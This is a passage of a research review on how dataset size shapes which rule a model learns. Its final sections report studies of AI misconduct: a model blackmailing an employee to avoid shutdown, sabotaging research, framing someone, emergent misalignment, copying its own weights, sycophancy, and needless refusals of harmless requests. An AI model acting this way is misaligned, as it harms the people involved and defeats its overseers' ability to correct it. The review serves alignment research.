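Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that two different thresholds separate recall from the general method. Their transformers read long sequences built from ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of K tables of how likely each symbol is to follow each other symbol. A network could identify the table and recall its probabilities, or it could use the general method of counting what had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence.

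The first threshold, at about 94 tables, depends on whether the general circuit or the memorizing circuit develops faster. The general circuit takes roughly the same time to form however many tables there are, while memorizing takes longer as their number grows. With few tables, the memorizing circuit gets ahead. Whichever circuit is ahead receives more of the training signal, which holds the other back.

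Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how fast the network learned each competing solution. When they slowed the learning of the general circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they helped the network memorize by giving one of its layers the identity of the current table, the threshold rose about tenfold. The training sequences were the same in both cases. They then trained 64 networks at the threshold with different random starts. Some formed the general circuit early, and others hadn't formed it after 50,000 steps. A gradual shift in Bayesian odds doesn't explain this split between runs, so the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues is probably incomplete near this boundary.

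The second threshold, at about 7,000 tables, seems to reflect how much the network can store. Below it, the general method is temporary, and the network eventually memorizes the tables and returns to recall. The delay before it does so is roughly proportional to

1/(7,000 − K)²,

so it is about four times as long with 4,000 tables as with 1,000. Above the threshold, Gibson and colleagues expect the general method to last indefinitely. They had to extrapolate to find this limit, since a network that still uses the general method might switch if it trained for longer. A second estimate, from the fraction of tables that networks memorized, put the limit nearer 5,000.

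In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, removing one layer from the part that retrieves the probabilities lowered the limit about tenfold. This result, like the effect of width that Wurgaft and colleagues found, means that a larger network needs more varied tasks to keep the general method.

### More prompts from the same 24 tasks

To isolate dataset size, an experiment has to add prompts without adding tasks and rule out the effect of longer training. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026) did both in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*. They used the replica method to calculate how a single attention layer performs at the exact minimum of its training loss, so the number of training steps doesn't affect the result. In their main comparison, they kept 24 tasks and raised the number of prompts from 288 to 1.2 million. Simulations agreed well with the calculation.

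On the error scale used here, always answering zero would score 1. With 36,864 prompts, an attention layer followed by a trainable nonlinear function had an error of 0.061 on the training tasks and 0.421 on new tasks. With 1.2 million prompts, the errors were 0.046 and 0.354. According to the theory, the error on new tasks would be about 0.36 even with unlimited prompts. A second design, which transforms the inputs before the attention layer, had a lower error on the training tasks with 1.2 million prompts (0.037) but a higher error on new tasks (0.657).

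Each task is a direction in a 32-dimensional space. Twenty-four tasks can span at most 24 of those dimensions, so the model gets no information about the rest, however many prompts it sees. In this comparison, a large increase in dataset size alone did not produce a general method. For the first design, error peaked sharply near 1,024 prompts, where the number of prompts equals the number of weights in the attention matrix. But the peak appeared on both old and new tasks, and it marks severe overfitting, not a switch between methods. These layers are much simpler than the transformers in the other experiments, so a deeper network might behave differently.

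### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts in an environment, and training makes the behaviour that earns rewards more likely. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when the agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. The standard example is CoinRun, the coin-collecting game behind Levine's open problem. In the basic version, the coin is always at the right end of the level during training.

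Training on many levels of this kind does not teach an agent to seek the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps reached the coin in only 59% of test levels. That was slightly more often than a baseline agent that just moved or jumped to the right at random, and the difference could come from skill at avoiding monsters. As with the stars and moons, none of the 100,000 training levels distinguished the two rules.

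Small changes to the composition of the training data did help. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in some training levels and found that agents ignored it less often as the share of such levels rose. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, reports that a share of two per cent was enough to prevent the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another version of the game, in which letting the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

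Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried much smaller shares, from 0.001% to 10%, in three maze games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the mouse went to the corner instead of the cheese unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. A game with keys and chests had a similar threshold. In a third game, where the cheese usually sits on a dish, about 1% was enough.

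They also proved that a small share of levels with the cheese away from the corner may not be enough to teach a mouse to go to the cheese. Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner then gets an average reward within 0.01 of the best possible. If training can stop at any behaviour that close to the best, it can stop at this one. Adding more levels in the same proportions doesn't widen the gap.

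This argument differs from the Bayesian calculation, in which the *number* of distinguishing examples determines when the intended rule wins, and a small share only delays it. The experiments don't settle which account better describes these agents. In the cheese-on-a-dish game, training for substantially longer made the agent slightly more robust. Standard training kept generating new levels, so longer training also included more distinguishing ones. This suggests their number has some effect, but the extra training steps could also explain the improvement.

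A different training method can reduce the share of distinguishing levels a developer needs. The *regret* of an agent in a level is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward it gets. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used methods that look for high-regret levels and train on them more often. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods select those levels more often. In the corner game, all the versions they tested worked with a share of 1%. In the game with keys and chests, one version did worse than standard training because it estimated regret badly. The methods change the composition of the training data, and they usually need a few distinguishing levels to start from.

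The order of training can also influence an agent's goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of one shape and colour, then in many cases a different object, for three million steps per stage. Agents often still valued features of the first object after the second stage. If the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order could change the final preferences significantly. As with RoBERTa, earlier training affected what the model learned from later data, but Brown and Young varied the content and order of the stages, not the amount of data in them.

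### Which results isolate dataset size

Only the comparison by Gu and colleagues changes the number of examples while holding both the source and the degree of training fixed, and it shows no switch to the intended rule. The results on returning to recall are the next closest to isolating the number of examples, because the source stays the same, but each new prompt also adds training. Researchers could separate the effect of more data from that of more training by drawing datasets of different sizes from the same tasks and training on each for the same number of steps, repeating examples where necessary.

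The RoBERTa experiments need a different follow-up, because they varied the amount of *pretraining* data but not the number of fine-tuning sentences. They show that more pretraining data makes a model more likely to use grammar. The model pretrained on a billion words mostly kept the surface rule when 10 of the 10,000 fine-tuning sentences distinguished the two rules, and gave it up when 30 did. The follow-up would fine-tune the same model on 100,000 sentences and keep the share of distinguishing sentences at 0.1%, so that it sees 100 of them. The model should follow grammar if the number of these sentences matters, and keep the surface rule if their share matters.

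## How can a true jump be told from a steep but smooth change?

Suppose a developer trains one model at each of several dataset sizes. Between two neighbouring sizes, the share of test inputs that the model answers using the intended rule rises from 5% to 95%. Either a true jump or a steep but smooth change would produce this result. A gradual change might also look this sudden if the developer scored it in a misleading way or used too few runs.

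### Scores that create a jump

A score that counts only perfect answers can make steady improvement look sudden. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) explains why. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, it gets all L digits right with probability of about p^L. As p rises in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy on five-digit answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

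GPT-3's apparent jump in arithmetic became a smooth slope when researchers scored each answer by how far it was from the correct one. They also found that over 92% of the sudden abilities reported on a large collection of language tasks appeared under two scores, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. Small tests can also hide gradual improvement, because 100 questions can't distinguish an accuracy of 0.1% from zero.

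The choice of score doesn't explain every apparent jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored models on multiple-choice exams by the probability they gave to the correct option. Performance still began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain value.

A test of which rule a model follows can also make a smooth change look like a jump. In Li's logistic regression model with unlimited data, the weights change smoothly as the shortcut gets stronger, but the share of conflicting inputs classified according to the shortcut jumps from 0 to 100% when its weight overtakes the other feature's. The difference between the weights is a better order parameter. In a network whose weights are harder to interpret, a researcher can use the log-odds that the model gives to the intended rule's answer over the spurious rule's.

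### Averages that hide one

Averaging over training runs can have the opposite effect. Imagine that every run ends up following one of two rules. Runs of the first kind answer 5% of the conflicting inputs by the intended rule, and runs of the second kind answer 95% that way. More data changes only how many runs are of each kind:

| Dataset size | Runs that learn the intended rule | Average score | Most common score |
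|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 30% | 32% | 5% |
| 4,000 | 50% | 50% | 5% and 95% tie |
| 8,000 | 70% | 68% | 95% |
| 16,000 | 90% | 86% | 95% |

The average score rises smoothly, although no individual run scores between 5% and 95%. A developer who trained only once at each dataset size would have a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from the spurious rule to the intended one, and the size at which it appeared would depend on luck.

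In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. As the networks got wider or deeper, the most common accuracy jumped, while the average rose more smoothly. The runs formed two clusters even on a continuous error score, so the pass-or-fail score did not cause the split. The successful cluster appeared suddenly, at two attention heads or three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

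Zhao and colleagues also trained 80 networks per setting on the question task, in which a network can learn either sentence structure or word order. When 90% of the rule-inducing sentences favoured structure, three-layer networks clustered around 70% on the questions that distinguish the two rules. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The researchers varied the data mixture and network size, but not the dataset size.

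A few runs near an apparent threshold provide little evidence. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026), 9 of 20 runs with identical settings crossed a threshold for using one source of information, and none landed in a band around it. Even with 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 68%. In *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026), which does vary dataset size, two of three image-style generative models learned a difficult parity rule from 4,096 examples, but only one of three learned it from 65,536. With three runs at each size, that difference could easily be chance.

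### Repeating the measurement at several sizes

A first-order transition in a small system also produces two clusters whose proportions change gradually. To tell whether the change would become a true jump, physicists repeat the measurement on larger systems.

The toy learner with on/off weights shows what they look for. Its chance of picking the exact setting is:

| Examples per weight | 20 weights | 200 weights |
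|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 46% | 0.3% |
| 3.28 | 63% | 63% |
| 3.5 | 74% | 99.5% |

The larger network's curve is steeper, and the two curves cross at the critical ratio. In a smooth crossover, the curves would stop getting steeper once the networks were large enough.

Many order parameters also change in overall scale as the system grows, which can move or hide the crossing. Physicists therefore often plot the *Binder cumulant*,

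U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where m is the order parameter and the brackets mean an average over runs. Multiplying every m by the same number leaves U unchanged. In *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026), the curves of U for four sizes of weight matrix, from 128 to 1,024, cross at one value of the training step size. After rescaling, they fall on a single curve.

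Sharpening and crossing can rule out a crossover, but continuous transitions produce them too. A first-order transition should also give two peaks in the distribution of m, with a valley between them that deepens as the system grows. *Simulations in statistical physics and biology* describes Lee and Kosterlitz's test, which measures the barrier between the peaks as the logarithm of the ratio between peak and valley. This barrier grows with system size for a first-order transition and stays the same for a continuous one. The growth matters because two peaks at a few sizes don't establish a first-order transition, as *Critical behavior of O(2)xO(N) symmetric models* reports for magnets.

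Another test is to start training from each of the competing solutions. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, did this with a small linear network that could learn two features. From random weights, the network learned both in about 10 passes through the data. Under the same settings, it took about 5,500 passes from a solution that used only one feature, and more than 10,000 from a solution that used neither. The escape time grew exponentially with the batch size divided by the learning rate, so training with less random noise can keep a network trapped for much longer.

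The result would have appeared to depend on the starting point after 5,000 passes, but not after 20,000. Slow training near a continuous transition can leave a similar gap between runs with different starting points, so researchers need to train for longer and check whether the gap closes, and whether it takes longer to close in larger networks.

### Finite-size tests of grokking

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied several of these tests to grokking in clock-face addition. They enlarged the clock rather than the network, going from 53 hours to 251 in a first experiment and up to 397 in a second. At each size, they varied the fraction of all possible pairs used for training and trained 50 networks from different random starts.

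The order parameter measures how concentrated a network's internal activity is. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the variance in the five strongest directions and the variance in all the others. If those five directions hold 80% of the variance, it equals ln 4, or about 1.4. Networks that have learned the rule have more concentrated activity.

As the clock got larger, this quantity changed more steeply. The Binder curves crossed at a training fraction of about 0.39 in the first experiment and 0.418 in the second, which used more closely spaced fractions. The spread between the crossings for different pairs of sizes also fell, from 0.057 in the first experiment to 0.019 in the second.

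Bi and colleagues then looked at how much the order parameter varied between runs. At a true transition, the peak of this variation should keep growing with system size, while in a crossover it should level off. They compared a power law with a curve that levels off, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores a model's fit and penalizes extra parameters. The power law scored better by 11.4 points in the first experiment and 16.8 in the second, and differences above 10 usually count as strong evidence.

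Bi and colleagues acknowledge that this is strong evidence against only one crossover curve. That curve rises fastest at the start, so it would also fit badly if the variation between runs grew slowly, then quickly, and levelled off only on clocks with more than 397 hours. The second experiment tested only six sizes. The order parameter has no upper limit, so runs might vary more on larger clocks partly because networks that learn the rule have more concentrated activity there.

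The tests did not settle whether the transition is continuous or first-order. In the first experiment, the lowest value of the Binder cumulant extrapolated to about zero for an infinitely large clock, which suggests a continuous transition. In the second, it extrapolated to −0.67, which suggests a first-order one. But the distribution of results across runs had a single peak, and a first-order transition would normally produce two.

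A few unusual runs could explain a negative value. If 49 runs have m = 1 and one has m = 5, U is about −1.05, although there is no second population. *Observation of FSS for a First Order Phase Transition* reports that the Binder minimum can also be untrustworthy in physics, on grids of up to 256 × 256 sites, if correlations extend over thousands of sites.

The crossing may also depend on training time. On a 113-hour clock, a fraction of 0.4 is about 5,100 pairs, but Varma and colleagues saw networks generalize from about 2,000, sometimes after millions of steps. Bi and colleagues stopped at 40,000 steps. The networks differ in design, but the crossing may mark how much data a network needs to learn the rule within 40,000 steps, rather than how much it takes for the rule to become the better solution. Longer runs could test this.

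### The experiment the question needs

Bi and colleagues compared memorization with learning a rule, and Zhao and colleagues compared two rules but changed the mixture. A decisive experiment would keep two rules fixed and change only the number of examples.

*Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) comes fairly close to a full test. It varied both the number of training examples and the share of exceptions to a grammatical rule. A theory of how children learn language predicts that learners suddenly lose the rule once exceptions pass a certain number. The models' accuracy showed no significant drop at that number and fell gradually as the share of exceptions rose. A full test would also need a specific rival rule and a range of model sizes.

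Researchers could use the pictures of stars and moons, with labels that always match shape and match position in exactly 99 of every 100 pictures. They could double the dataset from 1,000 pictures up to about a million, which gives 11 sizes, then add more sizes wherever the learned rule seemed to change. With four network sizes and 100 runs of each combination, the first pass would take 4,400 small training runs. Each run would have a new random start and a new sample of pictures, because any one sample might be unusual.

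All the runs would train for the same number of steps with the same weight penalty. Some would then continue for much longer, to check that the result had settled. The researchers would score each network on pictures where the rules conflict, using both its answer and the log-odds between the two possible answers.

Larger networks might switch at larger dataset sizes, so the width of the switch should be measured relative to its position. If small networks switch between 8,000 and 16,000 pictures and large ones between 30,000 and 60,000, the switch hasn't sharpened. If the large ones switch between 30,000 and 33,000, it has. The possible results would mean different things:

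| Runs near the switch | In larger networks | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| All shift gradually from position to shape | The switch stops sharpening | Crossover |
| All begin to shift at a definite size | The bend sharpens and runs vary more at that size | Continuous transition |
| Each follows one rule or the other | The switch keeps sharpening and in-between runs disappear | First-order transition |
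| Each follows one rule or the other | The switch doesn't sharpen | The random start decides, and more data only changes the odds |

If every network still used position at a million pictures, any critical dataset size for those networks and that amount of training would have to be above a million. Even a clear switch might be hard to classify as a jump or a smooth change. In a physical model with a known first-order transition, *Numerical Study of Finite Size Scaling for First Order Phase Transitions* found that the expected behaviour appeared only on extremely large grids.

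A second set of runs would start from networks that already used shape. If these networks kept using shape on datasets from which new networks learned position, the researchers could compare the two groups' training losses, including the weight penalty. A lower loss for the shape networks would mean the data already favoured shape but training had failed to find it in the new networks. If the position networks had the lower loss, the shape networks would be stuck in a worse solution.

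### Would there be warning signs?

According to *Statistical physics of inference* (2015), a system's fluctuations grow and its response slows as it nears a continuous transition. A developer might therefore see runs disagree more and take longer to settle before the model's rule changes. A first-order transition may happen without either sign.

With enough runs, a few might switch early. But if 1% of runs follow the other rule, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 runs will, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 runs. If the switch sharpens with network size, early switches become rarer in larger networks at the same relative distance from the threshold.

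Comparing the two solutions directly could give an earlier warning. In the toy network with 20 weights, the exact solution's free energy is 5.9 points higher than its rivals' after 10 examples and 4.8 points higher after 20. A straight line through those two gaps reaches zero at 66 examples, the correct critical size, even though the learner still almost always picks a rough setting at 20. In a real network, the gap may not shrink in a straight line, and a developer could measure it only after identifying the rival rule and training a network to follow it.

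Researchers have had some success at predicting sudden changes as models grow or train for longer. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) used fine-tuned versions of weaker models to predict when an ability would appear with more pretraining. On two tasks, the predictions worked using models trained with about a quarter of the computing power needed for the ability to appear, but two other tasks required models trained with about half.

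Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random start. Attention to the previous word appeared about 975 steps, or 15% of training, before the ability to continue repeated patterns. The training loss gave only about 50 steps of warning. But when Howe made attention to the previous word useful for a different purpose and prevented the ability from developing, the signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs. Combining it with early signs of the ability in the model's behaviour removed the false alarms. A warning sign that more data will change a model's rule would need the same kind of check, on networks whose rule is known not to change.

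## What happens when safety data is scaled up?

*Safety data* is training material meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, such as refusals of dangerous requests or documents about how an AI system should act. Several groups have trained language models on different amounts of it. In some experiments the benefit levelled off early, in others it kept growing slowly, and in one it partly reversed. The only apparent jump came from changing the mixture of data while keeping the amount the same.

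### Refusing harmful requests

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests. The model could already follow instructions but had no safety training. They used seven training sets of 600 to 1,800 examples and tested each resulting model on 2,000 other requests from the same source.

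The share of unsafe answers fell from 2.75% with 600 examples to 1.00% with 1,000, and then only to 0.70% with 1,800. The last drop, from 20 unsafe answers to 14, could be chance. A rate this close to zero has little room to fall, so it would level off whether or not the model had learned the intended rule.

The researchers ran harder tests on larger datasets. They used six outside sets of harmful requests, some worded to get around safety training, and five sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous. They compared a random sample of 2,400 examples from each dataset with the full dataset, to keep the composition the same. The table gives average results for two public datasets.

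| Model | Training data | Examples | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | TRIDENT-Edge | 2,400 → 19,000 | 2.3% → 2.0% | 52% → 49% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | TRIDENT-Edge | 2,400 → 19,000 | 5.1% → 2.8% | 35% → 40% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | WildJailbreak | 2,400 → 262,000 | 17.7% → 10.8% | 37% → 29% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | WildJailbreak | 2,400 → 262,000 | 10.2% → 10.1% | 33% → 28% |

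Training on about a hundred times more WildJailbreak data reduced unsafe answers from the Llama model but not from the Qwen model. The source of the data mattered more than the amount. In both models, 2,400 examples from TRIDENT-Edge led to fewer unsafe answers than all 262,000 from WildJailbreak.

The last column is relevant to which of two rules the models learned, the intended rule of refusing harmful requests or a spurious rule of refusing anything that sounds dangerous. TRIDENT-Edge has no harmless requests, so the two rules give the same result on all its examples. WildJailbreak also includes distinguishing examples, which are harmless requests that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers. Enlarging TRIDENT-Edge made needless refusals slightly rarer in one model and more common in the other, while enlarging WildJailbreak made them rarer in both. This fits the theory, in which more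 data can separate two rules only if some of the data distinguishes them. The evidence is weak because there are only two sizes per dataset and the larger sets also meant more training steps.

Changing the mixture of examples required far less data than scaling up. Li and colleagues combined 1,200 harmful requests, chosen to cover many kinds of risk, with 1,200 harmless ones rewritten to sound dangerous. After training on these 2,400 examples, the Llama model refused 28% of harmless requests, about the same share as after training on all of WildJailbreak. It gave unsafe answers 4.4% of the time.

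### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Developers can also add safety data during *midtraining*, which is further training on selected documents after general pretraining and before the final stage, when the model is trained to be an assistant. The AI company Anthropic has tried this with documents about its constitution, a statement of how its Claude models should act, and with fictional stories about AIs that behave well.

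One test in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the model access to a company's emails. The model learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the test measures behaviour outside the training distribution. Models trained on more text generally did better, and the researchers expect further gains from still larger sets. The smaller sets weren't random samples of the larger ones, so the composition of the data changed somewhat with the amount, though the researchers think this made little difference.

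In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). From the start, one model's training text also included documents in which AIs face a high-stakes choice and act well, which made up about 1% of the text. They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action.

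The extra documents reduced how often the model chose the misaligned action from 45% to 9% on questions that had matching documents, and from 40% to 6% on questions that had none. The benefit extended to new scenarios, although one AI model had written both groups of questions in the same two-option format. The benefit also remained after ordinary assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with the extra documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on questions that had matching documents, compared with 34% for the model without them.

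The main comparison used only one amount of safety data, so it can't show whether the improvement is gradual or sudden as the amount increases. Adding the safety documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. A much smaller amount may be enough, or documents may have more effect late in training.

Documents about misbehaving AIs had a weaker effect than documents about well-behaved AIs. They raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on questions with matching documents and left it at 40% on the others.

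### When more safety data makes a model worse

Training data sometimes teaches a useful skill and a bad habit together. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to keep the habit from spreading. They invented a marker word for a "quarantine" mode, then midtrained a model on documents in which AIs misbehave in that mode and behave well everywhere else. They fine-tuned the model on about 18,400 conversations containing risky medical, financial and sports advice, with instructions that placed it in quarantine mode. Finally, they tested it without the marker.

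To see how the amount of midtraining data affected the result, they trained nine versions of a 120-billion-parameter model on 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens of these documents. Every dataset came from the same pool, with the same three kinds of misbehaviour in equal parts.

| Quarantine documents | Risky advice on new questions | Misalignment on six broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
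| 300 million tokens | 26% | 19% |
| 1.8 billion tokens | 38% | 26% |

The broader tests included questions about the model's goals and an offer to help it copy its own weights to another computer. Training on 10 million tokens of the documents had little effect, and misalignment was lowest at 300 million. It rose again with larger amounts, but even the largest dataset left it lower than training without the documents.

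The researchers midtrained only one model at each size. Another model, trained on a separate 300 million tokens, scored 21% and 17%, so differences of a few points can arise by chance. The rise in risky advice from 26% to 38% is larger than that, but the rise on the broader tests is less certain.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model learned the two parts of each document unequally. Every document describes an AI misbehaving and adds that this happens only in quarantine mode. Language models are known to learn descriptions more readily than the negations and conditions attached to them. With enough documents, the misbehaviour might therefore influence the model more than the condition does. They haven't tested this explanation. Nguyen and colleagues calculated that the test error of ridge regression can fall and then rise in the same way, also without a jump.

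The best amount also depends on the model. The researchers chose their settings for the 120-billion-weight model. The same settings didn't work consistently on a model with 30 billion weights. On one with 550 billion, they reduced broad misalignment but had little effect on risky advice.

### Conflicting examples

Midtraining might help when the later fine-tuning data fits two rules equally well, because it could teach the model in advance which one its developers mean. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that chose which of five ships to send on a trading run. The models could follow a charter with seven rules or pick the cheapest ship. The researchers midtrained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then fine-tuned each model on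 8,192 examples in which following the charter and picking the cheapest ship gave the same answer.

These examples, like the pictures of stars and moons, fit both rules, so the midtraining determined which one the model learned. The main model had about 110 billion weights and was midtrained on 190 million tokens. On new examples where the rules conflicted, the charter version followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit version chose the most profitable ship 92% of the time.

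Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the midtraining. The charter version followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit version chose profit 46% of the time. The pattern held for models with 12 and 27 billion weights and for midtraining sets of up to a billion tokens. Changing the mixture of fine-tuning examples consistently made more difference than a large change in the amount of midtraining.

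A Bayesian learner would respond in a similar way. Midtraining acts like a prior, and the 8,028 ambiguous examples favour neither rule. Suppose each conflicting example lowers the charter rule's score by 2 points, the gap assumed in the earlier calculations. The 164 conflicting examples then lower it by 328 points, enough to overturn a prior that favours the charter rule by more than 10¹⁴⁰ to one. A developer who relies on midtraining therefore needs to know whether later training contains even a few dozen examples that contradict it.

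It is less clear that the model switched from one rule to the other. After the 2% replacement, the charter version followed the charter less often the more it had to give up to do so, which looks more like a compromise between the rules. In conversation, its answers about the charter were about as accurate and supportive as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

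Midtraining was also a weak way to teach rules that fine-tuning didn't demonstrate. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered five of the seven charter rules and always followed the charter. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in the model with 27 billion weights. The gains were smaller when the midtraining documents described those two rules instead of demonstrating them. So a larger set of documents may not make up for missing demonstrations.

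Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may midtrain differently, and the assistant training in these experiments was much shorter than a company's would be. Still, when the experiments tested the question directly, a large amount of one kind of data did not outweigh a small amount of another.

### The kind of data matters more than the amount

Kutasov and colleagues also measured how well different kinds of fine-tuning data prevented misconduct. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

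| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of those | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Roughly tripling the amount of the better test-like data cut misconduct from about 3% to 1%, a gradual gain. Training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The advice data also resembled the test less, because in it the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to give good advice. On a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice did best overall.

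The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely. Without this revision, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely lower than with no training.

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught the reasons for good behaviour. A related explanation is that a model trained to resist temptation in thousands of test-like scenes could learn either to act ethically or only to resist in scenes of that kind, and more of the same scenes would fit both rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenes, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained without them. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character still often change its behaviour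 only in narrow contexts.

Safety data can also accidentally teach a model a spurious rule. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, a language model with public training data. About 250 of its roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples pair a question based on a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, with an answer that rejects the premise. The model learned to reject true premises as well, and told users that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod.

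Those 250 questions make up less than 0.03% of the data, so a model can learn a spurious rule from a small share of the whole dataset. Whether it does probably depends on their share of similar examples. If almost every question with this wording has a false premise, always rejecting the premise fits the data as well as checking whether it's true. The fault became less common when the researchers removed some of the false-premise questions or added questions with true premises and ordinary answers, and the models still rejected more than 90% of false premises.

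Distinguishing examples may also need to resemble the cases that developers care about. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 2B, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Whenever a user in the training data proposed an answer, the answer was right, and the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Examples that corrected users about capital cities didn't stop it from agreeing with wrong arithmetic, and only corrections about common divisors did.

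### How much harmful data does it take?

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or dangerous medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is called *emergent misalignment*. If emergent misalignment started at a definite share of bad examples, developers would know how carefully to filter their data.

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) looked for such a threshold. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on code, finance, health and legal questions, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers correct, then tested for broad misalignment with unrelated questions. In finance, health and law, they saw noticeable misalignment only when fewer than 25% of the answers were correct. For code, the share of correct answers made almost no difference.

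However, the paper doesn't give a consistent threshold. It also describes 50% correct answers as the turning point, and its descriptions of the harm from 10–25% wrong answers range from insignificant to dramatic. With only five mixtures, a steep but gradual change would look much like a sudden jump.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the share of correct answers from the effect of their number, because every training set had 6,000 examples. Going from 10% to 25% correct replaces 900 wrong answers with right ones, raising the number of right answers from 600 to 1,500. The model may need the share of wrong answers to fall below a certain level, or it may need only about a thousand good examples, as in the refusal experiments. Training on 60,000 examples with the same shares would help distinguish these explanations.

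In theory, the share of safety or harmful examples sets the direction in which more data pushes the model, and their number determines whether the evidence outweighs the model's prior preferences. None of these studies varies the share and the number separately.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion weights on harmful examples of one task in one subject, such as medical advice. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task in other subjects than to other tasks in the same subject. A model trained to give bad medical advice was therefore more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries. A filter or test that covers only the subject of the bad data could miss much of the misalignment.

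Further training on good examples of almost any one task in one subject brought misalignment close to zero. Preventing misalignment seems to be harder than reversing it. Azarbal and colleagues mixed about 300 examples of good behaviour into a set of harmful medical advice and found that Qwen3-8B still became broadly misaligned. Giving the good examples more weight prevented this, but the model then learned less of the intended task. Reversal may have been easier because the harmful training had already ended, rather than continuing alongside the good examples.

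### Are any of these changes phase transitions?

So far there is little reason to expect a first-order transition, which needs two separate solutions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a second solution in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice and varied the learning rate in several ways, hoping that some runs would learn the advice equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. None did to a meaningful degree. Across most combinations of model and data, misalignment increased smoothly as the training loss fell. There could still be a better solution that these training schedules didn't reach.

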